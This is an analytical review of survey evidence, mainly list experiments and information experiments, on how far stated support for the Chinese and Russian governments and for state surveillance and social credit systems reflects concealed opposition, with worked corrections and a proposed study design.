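Carter and colleagues also asked respondents directly whether they would be willing to join a protest against the government. Of those asked, 22 per cent said they would and 64 per cent said they would not. Among those unwilling, 92 per cent said this was because they supported government policies and 8 per cent because they feared the consequences. When the statement "I would not participate … because I am afraid" appeared on a list, nearly 40 per cent of respondents agreed with it.

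The 40 per cent is a share of the whole sample, but the 8 per cent is a share only of the people who ruled out protest. That is about 5 per cent of the whole sample, so the true gap is even larger. But the direct question made people choose between fear and support, whereas someone answering a list could agree that fear kept them at home and still approve of the government. The 40 per cent may therefore include many sincere supporters. It is still the best evidence in the study that the lists picked up something the direct questions missed, since undercounting would have lowered this figure. It is also hard to explain why 22 per cent told a survey company that they might protest if nearly everybody hides criticism.

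### Is the list estimate an upper bound?

Carter and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on support for the party. They reason that people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either, and will still count the government among the things they support. This is plausible, since the researchers recorded respondents' internet addresses to place them in counties, and a cautious person would assume that someone was doing so. They also note that the list figures were lowest for the statement that mentions the leadership least, which would make sense if people still felt unsafe answering about Xi. But a person can sincerely back Xi without agreeing that no other system of government is better, and support in the direct answers followed the same order across the statements.

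Artificial deflation pushes estimates the other way. The researchers' appendix describes several checks, including an attention test and a reanalysis without corrections for floor and ceiling effects, but no placebo list. Nicholson and Huang do not report one either. Carter and colleagues ran Blair and Imai's test for design effects and found no sign of them. But when a government is popular, that test is poor at detecting forgotten items, so passing it is weak evidence against deflation. Without a placebo list, nobody knows which error is larger, so the estimate of 65 to 70 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

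The Russian placebo lists undercounted support for Fidel Castro by 9 points in 2015 and by 22 in 2021. If the Chinese lists undercounted Xi's support by 9 points, his true support would be 74 to 79 per cent. If they undercounted it by 22 points, it would be 87 to 92 per cent, close to the direct answers. Nobody has published a placebo experiment for China, and it is unclear whether either correction suits Chinese respondents filling in an online form. These figures therefore only show how much the estimate depends on the size of the undercount.

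Careless counting is another possible cause of the gap. In a test reported in the appendix, the researchers asked directly about three harmless matters, such as whether people enjoyed hiking, and later put them in a list. About half of the respondents gave a count that did not match their earlier answers. If half the sample had counted at random, 94 per cent support for Xi would have appeared as about 72 per cent, which would account for most of the gap between the direct and list estimates. However, the results stayed much the same when the researchers dropped the people whose counts didn't match. The estimates should have risen noticeably if random counting had been the main cause. This check would not detect undercounting that occurs only on longer lists.

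Some of the gap may also come from people who answered both questions honestly. The direct figures include everyone who agreed even slightly that they supported Xi, though strong agreement was the most common answer. People who agreed only slightly might leave him out when counting the statements they agree with. Yudin made a similar point about Putin's supporters in Russia.

Carter and colleagues also say that the Chinese falsify their preferences at nearly three times the Russian rate, using the gap of about 7 points that Frye and colleagues found in Russia in early 2015. In November 2020, when the second Chinese survey was under way, the Russian gaps were 9 and 13 points, and in 2021 and 2022 they were between 19 and 29. On the later figures, the two countries are about level. Based on their placebo lists, Frye and colleagues attributed most of the later gaps to undercounting, whereas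 Carter and colleagues, who had no placebo, attributed gaps of the same size to fear. The Russian interviews were also face to face, so even equal gaps would not show that the two peoples were equally afraid.

### Who conceals, and why it matters for explanations

If scholars knew which people hide their views, they could correct for it. Carter and colleagues suspect that ethnic minorities, who face more repression than the Han majority, hide theirs. In their list experiments, Han respondents supported Xi by about 20 points more than minority respondents did. They report that Han respondents were less supportive when asked directly, which would mean that minorities were exaggerating their support. Han respondents were less supportive on the direct questions in June, but the appendix shows that they were 3 to 6 points more supportive in November. The list estimates for minorities are also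 very uncertain because each survey had only about 200 minority respondents.

Jiang and Yang (2016) studied the question without using a list. They treated a political purge as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might by design. A purge makes disloyalty look more dangerous almost overnight, while the roads, schools and incomes by which people might judge the government stay the same. A sudden rise in declared support is then more likely to come from caution than from gratitude, although a purge of corrupt officials could also increase sincere approval. Li, Lü and colleagues list Jiang and Yang among the scholars who have shown that falsification inflates trust in the Chinese government. Undercounting cannot explain Jiang and Yang's result because their method involves no counting.

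Jiang and Yang found more falsification among better educated people. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) reported the most among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, high-income but not low-income respondents overstated their trust. Li, Lü and colleagues observe that, overall, better-off people seem more likely to answer falsely and poorer people more likely to give no answer, perhaps because some of them do not understand the question. The studies' findings differ on age, party membership and, to some extent, education.

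This creates a problem for research on why people support the government. Many scholars attribute approval to performance, including the pensions and health insurance that China extended to the countryside in the 2000s. They usually compare how much people with and without these benefits say they trust officials. But stated trust is the share who truly trust officials plus the share who falsely say so:

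difference in stated trust = difference in true trust + difference in false claims of trust

Suppose, in an invented example, that 30 per cent of both pensioners and other people truly trust county officials, and that another 15 per cent of pensioners and 10 per cent of the others falsely claim to. Stated trust is then 45 per cent among pensioners and 40 per cent among the rest. A researcher would conclude that the pension had raised trust in officials by 5 points, when it had not raised it at all. If the others had lied more often than pensioners, the same research would have hidden a real effect. Because scholars don't agree on who falsifies, they cannot tell whether such a comparison will overstate or understate the effect.

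Li, Lü and colleagues looked for this error in their two national surveys, comparing only the 74 prefectures that both had covered. In the direct answers, people with health insurance, a pension or the new rural pension trusted county officials significantly more than people without them. In the list data, these links were close to zero or negative, and none was statistically significant. Careless counting would weaken a real link in the list data in proportion to the number of careless people, but it should not remove the link entirely.

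They then tested whether other methods could produce reliable estimates from the direct answers. One method follows the same people over time, which cancels out any lie a person tells in every survey. Another compares counties that introduced the rural pension earlier and later, and a third compares people just below and just above 60, the age at which payments begin. All three gave effects near zero, as the list did. These results fit the theory that concealment created the link, but they also fit a simpler one, that people who already trust officials are more likely to enrol. The list result counts against the simpler theory, because sincere trust should have shown up there too.

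This weakens one argument for taking Chinese approval at face value. The rise in satisfaction that Cunningham and colleagues found among poorer people looks like honest gratitude for new welfare spending, but part of it would be insincere if some recipients felt obliged to sound grateful. Li, Lü and colleagues tested only trust in county officials. They expect people to conceal more about national leaders, but they haven't measured this in the same way.

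### The case that most answers are truthful

Tang accepts that some respondents hide their views but thinks the picture of China as a police state is out of date. Tang cites King, Pan and Roberts, who found that Chinese internet users criticised the government sharply as long as they did not call for organised action. In a 2012 survey of workers, nearly half reported a labour dispute in the previous two years. People who trusted the central government were also more likely to protest, which Tang takes as a sign that they are not too frightened to complain. But most of this protest is against local officials or employers, and someone who marches against a county government may still think it unwise to criticise Xi Jinping to a stranger.

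Tang also cites surveys from before the Tiananmen protests. From 1987 to 1989, a think tank under the reformist leader Zhao Ziyang surveyed city dwellers twice a year. Yang Guansan, who led the survey team, saw dissatisfaction with inflation, unemployment and government inefficiency rising fast, and early in 1989 he warned Zhao of unrest. The protests began that April. After the crackdown, the authorities accused Yang of instigating the protests and imprisoned him. Respondents had evidently been willing to complain to a state institute, and direct questions had picked up a real change in opinion. But the late 1980s were a more open time, and Yang's imprisonment gave later pollsters a reason for caution.

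Other researchers have found that fear has little effect on survey answers. *Decoding Political Trust in China* (Lianjiang Li, 2021) reports that Tianjian Shi tested whether political fear affected answers about trust and concluded that it did not. Li, Lü and colleagues cite three more studies suggesting that fear cannot adequately explain the high level of trust. Carter and colleagues report that none of the eight experts on a 2022 conference panel about Chinese survey methods had heard of reprisals against a respondent. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* cites recent evidence of limited falsification, but that evidence has less bearing on China because it comes from Frye and colleagues' work in Russia and Shen and Truex's comparison of many countries, in which China was one of the exceptions.

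Implicit association tests give this side less support than they first appear to. *In Government We Trust*, the study by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson that Hickel quotes, did find implicit trust, but also found that it was unrelated to stated trust. A population can score high on both measures even if people who quickly link the government with pleasant words are no more likely than others to say they trust it. More educated people and city residents tended to show more implicit trust but state less trust. Carter and colleagues add that people who have internalised the threat of punishment may quickly link the government with pleasant words out of self-protection.

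### Where the two sides agree

Nobody in this dispute claims that the figure of 90 per cent or more is an exact measure of sincere support. Even Tang thinks that up to a tenth of respondents hide their unhappiness. At the other extreme, Carter and colleagues still estimate that about two-thirds of people support Xi. Truex describes the debate as one between extremely high levels of underlying support and "just pretty high levels". Every study that asked about both central and local government found more trust in the central government, though in the list experiments the difference is often within the margin of error.

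Agreement is weaker on the political system itself. By Carter and colleagues' list estimate, just over half of people believe China's system is best. Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang that combined interviews with 62 people and an online survey using a technique for sensitive questions. About 42 per cent opposed the present authoritarian system, and about half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. So people who hide opposition to the party may not want elections. These figures come from online samples too. Truex wrote in 2025 that researchers still lacked a good national sample combined with a valid method for sensitive questions. The later national study by Li, Lü and colleagues fills that gap only for county officials.

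Even a truthful answer can overstate support. Lianjiang Li reanalysed a national survey of 3,473 people, 85 per cent of whom said they trusted the central government. He interprets trust in the central government as a belief that the leadership means well, and trust in local government as a belief that the leadership can make its officials behave. He used software to sort respondents by their answers about both, and classed only 18 per cent as trusting the leadership fully. Another 34 per cent trusted its intentions more than its abilities, and 33 per cent were sceptical of both. The classification depends on this interpretation, and people may instead distrust a county chief for purely local reasons. If Li is right, a third of the country could honestly tell an interviewer that they trust the central government while doubting both its motives and its control over its officials.

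## How much support for state surveillance could be hidden opposition?

Estimates of hidden opposition to leaders do not show how many people privately object to surveillance, because a person may support a government without wanting it to read their messages. Researchers do not appear to have published a list experiment, or any other indirect estimate, of support for state surveillance. When surveys ask directly, many people already say they oppose it, especially the most intrusive kinds.

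### What people say when asked directly

In a nationally representative 2018 survey in China, 82.2 per cent of respondents supported camera surveillance, 61.1 per cent supported monitoring e-mail and the internet, and just over 53 per cent supported collecting intelligence on everyone in the country. The researchers chose 50 counties, drew dwellings at random within small areas of each, and selected a respondent from each household. This sampling method reaches older and rural people whom online panels tend to miss.

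People who were satisfied with the regime and people who valued social stability were more likely to support surveillance. Sincere answers would produce this pattern, but so would cautious people approving of everything they were asked about. The researchers checked their results against two measures of how sensitive respondents found the survey, but frightened respondents may also hide their fear.

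Support also depends on what the state monitors. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises an early 2020 online survey of 1,173 urban adults about social credit systems, in which local authorities record people's behaviour and punish those with poor records. Three-quarters of respondents supported monitoring misbehaviour on trains and 74 per cent supported monitoring the spread of rumours online, but only 49 per cent supported monitoring people who protest or petition the government. Views on punishment varied too. For people with poor records, 77 per cent would restrict their travel, but only 42 per cent would keep their children out of private schools.

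Members of the Communist Party and people with relatives in government jobs were less supportive than others. Chen and Zhan also found party members less favourable to cameras in both public places and residential areas. Party members arguably have more to lose from a disloyal answer, so these findings count against the idea that fear of punishment produces most of the approval. But party members may feel safer than other people, or know more about how the systems work.

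In spring 2023, Chen and Zhan surveyed 2,133 mostly young internet users, who rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 4 ("strongly support"). The survey had no neutral option because people can use one to avoid a sensitive question. The average rating was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 3.30 for cameras in residential areas, 2.7 for tracking phone locations and 2.2 for analysing people's phone activity, including conversations and searches.

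An average of 2.2 on this scale means that at least 40 per cent of respondents openly opposed the analysis of phone use, with the minimum reached only if every supporter chose 3 and every opponent chose 1. By the same reasoning, at least two-thirds supported cameras in public places. Three-quarters of the sample had first read about political uses of surveillance, which lowered the ratings somewhat, but the opponents still told a Chinese survey company that they opposed something their government does.

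Chinese respondents are even more openly critical of private companies. The Star's *Survey* (2021) reports that 87 per cent of 1,515 people polled by the think tank of the Beijing News, a state media outlet, opposed facial recognition in commercial areas. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* describes an earlier survey, by a think tank linked to another newspaper, in which 80 per cent worried about their personal data. Criticising a shopping centre is safe, so these polls do not show what people think of the police using the same cameras. But they make it unlikely that the 67 per cent who accepted facial recognition in the four-country survey of 2019 accepted it everywhere and for everyone.

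Russians were more divided about facial recognition than about Putin. *55% of Russians are opposed to total face recognition* (Saltanova, 2022) reports an August 2021 survey that asked 2,007 people about the cameras already installed in many residential areas. In the survey, 35 per cent thought the cameras should recognise everybody's face, while 55 per cent thought they should be limited to finding intruders and recording dangerous situations. The larger group was not rejecting facial recognition, because the question offered a choice between two versions of a state programme. Neither answer was disloyal, which may be why so many people chose the narrower version.

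Answers in democracies also change with the wording of the question. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency, Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reported an experiment in which Americans were more supportive of the agency's data collection if the question mentioned court approval or terrorism. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* covers a comparison of China, Germany, Britain and the United States, which found that fear of a terrorist attack mattered more to Americans than to people in some of the other countries. In the Chinese survey of 2018, concern about terrorism was not significantly associated with support for surveillance. A national figure for "support" therefore depends partly on which justification people have in mind, so a difference between two countries' figures is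 weak evidence of which population is hiding more opposition.

### The nearest thing to an indirect estimate

The closest list experiment is about censorship. For the master's thesis *Do Citizens in Authoritarian Countries Censor Themselves?* (2014), Dai and nine students surveyed passengers at 53 randomly chosen Beijing subway stations in the winter of 2013–14. They collected 906 paper questionnaires in three versions, two for the list experiment and one with direct questions.

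| Statement | Agree when asked directly | List estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has the legal power to censor the internet | 62% | 58% | 4 |
| China's present political system suits it best | 72% | 53% | 20 |
| The government can adjust its policies to meet people's demands | 73% | 63% | 10 |
| Reports of top leaders' great private wealth are probably true | 56% | 39% | 17 |
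| My house should be mine forever | 87% | 51% | 36 |
| The dispute over the Diaoyu Islands does not affect my life | 10% | 16% | −6 |

Dai concluded that more than half of Beijing's citizens accept the government's power to censor and that those who do not are willing to say so. The 4-point gap is too uncertain to establish this. If each group had about 300 people, the typical values that Blair and colleagues give for list experiments imply a margin of error of about 16 points, so the data are consistent with both no concealment and 20 points of it. The survey statement is also about what the law allows, and a person can believe that a power is legal but dislike how the government uses it.

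The rest of the table suggests that the lists undercounted agreement. Saying that the leaders are secretly rich is a criticism, so fear should have made agreement more common on the list than in direct answers, but it was 17 points less common. Dai attributes this to many people never having heard the reports, which China censors, and not counting a statement they were unsure about. The largest gap was on home ownership, where Dai had expected little difference because people discuss property freely. If undercounting had been equally strong on every list, the small gap on censorship would mean that people privately approve of it more than they admit. It seems more likely that the error differed from list to list, in which case none of the six gaps is a reliable measure of concealment.

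Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, used a different method to study surveillance as well as censorship. In the summer of 2023, 4,507 Chinese internet users read a short story about a fictional person, Xiao Zhang. In most versions the state monitored Xiao Zhang, censored what he or she could see and say, or did both. Respondents rated how far they would understand, accept, be satisfied with and support these practices in Xiao Zhang's place. They also rated the state's digital practices in their own lives. Guo and Kostka reasoned that people would be more guarded about the real state than about a fictional situation. The real-life ratings averaged 4.9 per cent more favourable, which they took as a sign of moderate self-censorship.

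This figure is a difference between average ratings, not a measure of how many people gave a false answer, so it can't be compared with the gaps from list experiments. The two questions also describe different situations. Someone who objects to the state reading Xiao Zhang's messages, but believes it doesn't read their own, would give a more favourable answer about real life without hiding anything. Guo and Kostka suggest that people may be rationalising what the state does. They add that even a question about a fictional person may make respondents wary, in which case the difference would understate the concealment.

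In Guo and Kostka's interviews before the survey, some people were openly hostile to surveillance aimed at individuals. One was disgusted that WeChat monitors private conversations. Few people minded street cameras, and one said that "only criminals will mind". People who speak this freely to foreign-based researchers may be bolder than average, but the ratings that Chen and Zhan collected online show the same contrast.

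*Determinants of consent to personal data surveillance*, a Russian experiment by Rodionova, Sedashov and colleagues, used a design similar to an endorsement experiment. It varied the kind of data, who collects it and whether people have any choice, and measured how these changed participants' consent. People accepted surveillance by the state more readily than surveillance by other bodies, and whether it was compulsory made no difference to their consent. As in an endorsement experiment, greater acceptance of state surveillance could reflect either trust in the state or fear of objecting to it by name, and the design gives no estimate of how many people sincerely approve.

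The main gap in the evidence on consent to surveillance is the lack of an indirect estimate. Guo and Kostka say their design cannot measure the full extent of the bias and recommend that future researchers use list experiments, endorsement experiments or randomized response. The indirect studies they cite are about support for the regime and trust in it.

### What borrowed corrections would imply

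Nobody has yet measured how much people conceal their views on surveillance, so the only way to put a number on it is to borrow a gap from questions about the government. The following illustrative calculation subtracts two such gaps from the 2018 Chinese figures: Blair and colleagues' 14-point average for support for authoritarian governments, and the 28.5 points by which Carter and colleagues think direct surveys overstate support for the Chinese Communist Party.

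| Policy | Support when asked directly | Minus 14 points | Minus 28.5 points | Correction that would end the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera surveillance | 82% | 68% | 54% | 32 points |
| Monitoring e-mail and the internet | 61% | 47% | 33% | 11 points |
| Collecting intelligence on everyone | 53% | 39% | 25% | 3 points |

Cameras keep majority support under both corrections, while the other two policies lose it. The last column, which doesn't depend on either borrowed figure, shows what share of stated supporters would have to be insincere for the majority to disappear. That share is nearly two in five for cameras, but only one in seventeen for collecting intelligence on everyone. Even the 4-point gap in Tang's survey, the smallest of the Chinese estimates, would remove the majority for collecting intelligence on everyone.

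True support could fall outside the range these columns show. In Carter and colleagues' data, the gap for the statement that China's system of government is best was about 35 points, and subtracting that gap would put support for cameras at 47 per cent. Some of the people a correction removes from the "support" column may have no opinion, so they are not necessarily all opponents.

Subtracting 28.5 points from support for every policy also assumes that the same number of people lie about each one. This treats a third of the declared supporters of cameras as insincere, but more than half of the declared supporters of general intelligence-gathering. It may be more natural to assume that a fixed proportion of supporters are insincere. In Carter and colleagues' surveys, an average of about 91 per cent endorsed the three statements about Xi and the government when asked directly, so a gap of 28.5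 points means that 31 per cent of those who endorsed them were insincere. Applying that proportion to the 2018 figures gives 57 per cent support for cameras, 42 per cent for e-mail and internet monitoring, and 37 per cent for collecting intelligence on everyone. Only cameras have majority support under either method, but support for collecting intelligence on everyone is 12 points higher than under subtraction.

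### Why the corrections may be too large

Surveillance is probably a less dangerous subject than Xi Jinping. About 5 per cent of Carter and colleagues' respondents declined to say that they supported Xi, whereas 47 per cent of the 2018 sample did not endorse collecting intelligence on everyone. A correction based on the Xi question, on which almost nobody dares to dissent, may therefore not suit the surveillance question. Survey companies also seem to treat surveillance as less sensitive. Chen, Putterman and Ramos-Toro left political questions out of their study on Wenjuanxing because of the platform's rules, but Chen and Zhan used the same company to ask whether people supported surveillance. They even told some respondents that officials had used health codes to stop people withdrawing money from their banks, though taking their examples from state media probably made this easier.

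Some of the borrowed 14-point gap is also error in the method. In Frye and colleagues' placebo lists in Russia, artificial deflation could lower support for a harmless figure by 9 points or more. If 9 of the 14 points were deflation, the real correction would be 5 points, and support would be 77 per cent for cameras, 56 per cent for internet monitoring and 48 per cent for collecting intelligence on everyone. Internet monitoring would keep its majority. The 21 experiments behind the 14-point average also include Dai's item about home ownership, or one very like it, so the average includes gaps that have little to do with fear of the government. Leaving out that item's 36-point gap would lower a simple average only to about 13.

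### Why they may be too small

A question about surveillance, unlike one about pensions or schools, reminds people that the state may be watching. If many people think that only criminals mind being watched, someone who opposes monitoring may also worry that the interviewer will think they have something to hide, even if the government never sees the answer. Questions about trust in the government don't create this pressure, so a correction based on them would miss it.

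The survey method also matters. Magalhães and Aarslew, who looked for insincere support for democracy in the European Social Survey, build on evidence that people voice unpopular opinions more readily when no interviewer is present. The 2018 survey selected people at home, whereas Carter and colleagues' respondents answered online. If people overstate their support out of politeness to an interviewer, subtracting 28.5 points from its direct answers may be too little. But online answers leave a record that answers given in person may not, and people in China could worry more about that record than about an interviewer. The two Chinese list experiments with face-to-face interviews found gaps of 4 and 14 points, while those online found gaps of up to 35, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show the effect of the interviewer.

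A single correction would be wrong for many groups even if it were right on average, because people could easily misreport their views on surveillance in opposite directions. A civil servant may feel obliged to express support, while a student whose friends value privacy may be embarrassed to admit feeling safer with cameras. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* examines this problem. The 2018 answers also predate the pandemic health codes, which gave most Chinese people their first direct experience of software deciding where they could go.

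### A study that would measure it

A list experiment on surveillance would need a placebo list. One half of the sample would get a surveillance policy as the extra item, and the other half would get a harmless proposal. Within each half, some people would see the list with the extra item, and the rest would see the short list and then answer a direct question about that item. For each item, the gap is the support people state directly minus the support estimated from the lists. Subtracting the gap for the harmless proposal from the gap for surveillance would give the estimate of concealment.

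The harmless proposal would have to be about as popular as the surveillance policy, because the effect of careless counting depends on an item's popularity. Better street lighting might be a suitable match for cameras. For collecting intelligence on everyone, researchers would need a proposal that divides people almost evenly, such as changing the clocks in summer. The other items on each list should be opinions that officials cannot check.

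A study could survey 12,000 people, 6,000 for each kind of list. With Blair and colleagues' typical values, each list estimate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and each estimate from direct answers would have one of about 0.9. The gap between a list estimate and a direct estimate would then have a standard error of √(2.4² + 0.9²), or about 2.6 points, and the difference between the two gaps would have one of about 3.6. A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error, so this one could usually detect 10 points of real concealment. Researchers could then check whether a borrowed correction of 14 points is roughly right. If everybody answered both kinds of list, about 6,000 people would be enough, although longer questionnaires make people more careless.

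A crosswise survey of another group would provide a check, because forgetting an item on a long list cannot affect it. It would also be more precise. If the harmless statement is true of a quarter of people, the variance for a policy with about 50 per cent support is less than a third of the list's. Guessing pulls every result towards 50 per cent, so it would barely change the estimates for the more controversial policies. If a fifth of respondents guessed, honest support of 82 per cent for cameras would come out as 76 per cent, but honest support of 53 per cent for collecting intelligence on everyone would come out as about 52 per cent. A crosswise estimate far below 53 per cent would therefore be good evidence of concealment, provided that people who feared the question did not choose one answer because it seemed safer.

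Researchers would also have to decide who can see the answers. A tablet may hide a respondent's answer from the interviewer but not from whoever holds the data. In demographic surveys in Nigeria, people were less likely to give sensitive answers when analysts could still see each person's responses. Having respondents drop paper slips into a bag would avoid this problem. Randomly assigning some people to paper and others to an online form would show how much having an individual record affects what people say.

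Even this study could not answer every question in the table. Researchers would need more than 100,000 respondents with the same design to show that 3 points of concealment had turned minority support for collecting intelligence on everyone into an apparent majority. For cameras, a far smaller sample could give a useful answer, because hidden opposition would have to be ten times as large to change the result.

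## Does support last once people learn how surveillance is used?

Some people approve of police cameras only because they don't know about the cameras' political uses. They aren't hiding their views, so indirect questions can't detect them, but an information experiment can show how much support depends on this lack of knowledge.

Chance decides who reads a fact about surveillance before rating it, so, as in a list experiment, the effect is a simple difference between two groups:

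effect of the fact = mean support among those who read it − mean support among those who did not

The effect is an average over respondents who learn the fact for the first time and those who already knew it, who may not react at all. A small effect can mean either that the fact doesn't bother people or that most of them had already heard it. In both cases the remaining support is informed, at least about that fact, provided people took in the text and answered honestly.

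### Social credit and the state media

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether people support social credit because they don't know it can be used for repression. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* describes the experiment, in which 750 students at three Chinese universities rated the system out of 10 in 2019. Some first read about it punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some about it punishing a critic of the government, and some about both. The average rating was 7.5. Reading about the punished critic lowered support by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points. Reading about the drunk driver made no difference, presumably because the students had already heard about that use of the system.

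The students had probably heard little about the downsides of social credit. Xu and colleagues analysed 646 reports on it from China's three most important state media outlets and found that 2.8 per cent, or about 18, were negative. Only one contained a sentence about possible political repression, although at least ten local governments had included rules for punishing petitioners or protesters in their systems. Students who relied only on state media reacted more strongly to the text about a punished critic than the others did, which suggests that they learned something from it.

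In a survey of 2,028 internet users, Xu and colleagues also found that people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. This is weaker evidence, because people who already trust the government may be more likely to follow state news. *PSC Professors examine public support for China’s social credit system* (University of Rhode Island, 2026) describes research that found both media framing and the kind of behaviour monitored affect what Chinese citizens think of the system.

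Reading about one punished critic may also have led students to think such punishments were more common than they are. Most local social credit systems were platforms for sharing data between offices and made little use of advanced algorithms. The 12 per cent fall is therefore the effect of one striking example, and a balanced account might have had a smaller effect.

### From street cameras to private messages

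The table shows how much the texts about monitoring and repression lowered ratings in Chen and Zhan's experiments, compared with the ratings of people who read only about the benefits of surveillance. Ratings were on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Form of surveillance | Average rating, all groups | After reading about monitoring | After reading about repression | After reading about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
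| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Analysing phone use | 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

Only the first change, −0.05, is small enough to be due to chance. Reading about repression usually had a larger effect than reading about monitoring. Chen and Zhan attribute this to people being used to monitoring but less familiar with its use against particular individuals. They suggest that phone tracking lost the most support because the text reminded people of pandemic travel restrictions.

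Chen and Zhan report that reading both texts led to falls of 4, 5.4, 11.6 and 12.6 per cent. Their model adjusts for age, political trust and other characteristics, and leaves out 481 of the 2,133 respondents because of missing answers. With everyone included and no adjustment, the falls are about 3, 4, 10 and 10 per cent. Chen and Zhan got similar results when they estimated the missing answers, so the difference is not a serious problem.

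Percentage changes in an average rating are hard to interpret, however, because they depend on how the researchers number the answers. If the four answers ran from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the 12.6 per cent fall for phone use would become 23 per cent, even though the answers were the same. The number of people who moved is more useful. A fall of 0.12 would result if 12 people in 100 moved down one step and nobody else moved. If the text did not increase anyone's support, at most 12 people in 100 can have switched from supporting cameras in public places to opposing them. Some of the 12 may only have gone from "strongly support" to "support".

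Among people who had read both texts, the average rating for these cameras was still about 3.3, so at least 65 per cent supported them. Support for phone tracking was less secure. Its average rating fell from about 2.8 to about 2.6, close to the midpoint of 2.5, and up to 27 per cent of people could have changed sides. The average rating for analysis of phone use was below the midpoint even among people who had read only about the benefits.

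### Russian supporters of a state database

*Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) reported both the share of people who approved and the average rating. In October 2022, a polling organisation telephoned 2,462 Russians and described a "unified state digital archive" that would make it easier to deal with officials. The state could also combine the archive's data with other sources, such as camera footage, to find and prosecute people who violated law and order. Interviewers gave some respondents an example of a person the state might ban from public transport as a result.

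| Example given | Approve of the system |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| Somebody who broke a playground bench | 67.3% |
| Somebody who took part in an unauthorised protest | 45.9% |
| Both | 59.6% |

Support fell from 70.1 to 45.9 per cent in Karpa and Rochlitz's study, a loss of about a third of supporters. They call this "almost 25%", but the fall is 24 percentage points. They also report the same effect as an 8.8 per cent reduction in the average rating, which sounds much smaller. Chen and Zhan's falls of 11.6 and 12.6 per cent may therefore also represent large losses of support, but their article doesn't give the percentages of supporters needed to confirm this.

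Support was 14 points higher when the protester example came with the vandal example. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that the petty crime made the system seem less political. SCCEI's summary of the social credit experiment suggests that lost support may be hard to recover, because praise for the system did not increase support. The Russian result counts against this, at least when people hear both examples at once. A government that controls the news might therefore limit the loss of support by mentioning vandals whenever it mentions protesters.

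Karpa and Rochlitz repeated the experiment online in four other countries, with 1,000 people in each. Without an example, 74.8 per cent of respondents approved in Estonia, 66.7 per cent in Turkey, 65.9 per cent in Germany and 45.9 per cent in the United States. The protester example significantly reduced support in every country except the United States, where people aged 60 and over became more favourable. Support that depends on people not thinking about political uses is therefore common in democracies too.

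Karpa and Rochlitz also argue that Russians probably did not falsify their answers more than respondents in the other countries did, since Russian approval was in the middle of the range. This is weak evidence because countries can differ in their true opinions, and the Russians spoke to an interviewer while the others filled in a form. Even if a tenth of the Russians had approved out of fear, Russia would still have ranked above the United States and close to Germany.

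Unlike the Chinese students, Russians who relied on state media did not react more strongly than others, although they supported the system more in every group. Perhaps by October 2022 almost everyone in Russia knew that the state punished protesters, so the text told few people anything new. The scenario became less hypothetical while Karpa and Rochlitz were writing, as Russia began using facial recognition in the Moscow metro to find men avoiding conscription, and its online public services portal to deliver call-up orders.

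### Surveillance of everyone and surveillance of me

Guo and Kostka print the nine versions of their story about the fictional Xiao Zhang in *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing*. In one, a friend who works in "a relevant department" reveals that cameras in stations and streets record everybody's movements and faces. In another, Xiao Zhang realises that the authorities are recording his or her payments, journeys and chats. Respondents gave four ratings as if in Xiao Zhang's place and the same four for real life. Each set adds up to a score between 4 and 20, with a midpoint of 12.

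| Version of the story | Score in Xiao Zhang's place | Score for real life |
|---|---|---|
| No surveillance or censorship | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Cameras record everyone's face | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| The state records Xiao Zhang's payments, journeys and chats | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| The same, and Xiao Zhang's own posts disappear | 13.8 | 14.8 |

The camera story had no significant effect on either score. The story about personal data lowered both, but even the lowest scores were well above the midpoint. Differences between the nine stories explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes. People's attitudes to surveillance seem to depend much more on the views they held before the survey than on a paragraph they read during it.

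Only one of the eight stories involving surveillance or censorship, the one about personal data alone, significantly lowered the real-life score. This effect looks fragile because it largely disappeared when the story also included censorship, which should have made the state look worse. Guo and Kostka suspect that self-censorship and rationalising contributed to these weak results, but a story about an invented person may also have given people no new facts about their own lives.

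Guo and Kostka asked about feelings as well as attitudes. All eight stories significantly reduced positive feelings, such as happiness and security, but only three significantly increased negative ones, such as anger, fear and helplessness. They estimated that the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40 to 80 per cent of the effect on attitudes, compared with 3 to 10 per cent for the increase in negative feelings. These estimates are valid only if nothing else influenced both feelings and attitudes, which the experiment could not guarantee because it assigned only the stories at random. If they are roughly right, people who learn about surveillance mostly become less comfortable, and few become angry.

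Guo and Kostka's interviews with 64 people in ten cities suggest the same, since few interviewees minded street cameras. But the appendix lists two of the interviews behind this finding as examples of guarded conversations. Those two interviewees gave evasive answers and looked tense, so their indifference may have been partly caution. The 64 interviewees were also young and highly educated, and just over half already knew the researcher.

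Whether people feel watched personally or as part of a crowd may also matter in democracies. In *Testing Snowden’s Hypothesis Does Mere Awareness Drive Opposition to Government Surveillance?* (2020), a study of American opinion, the researchers suspect that most citizens do not think their own privacy is at risk. Someone who believes that only other people are targets can know how a system works and still approve of it.

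### Why cameras offend less than informers

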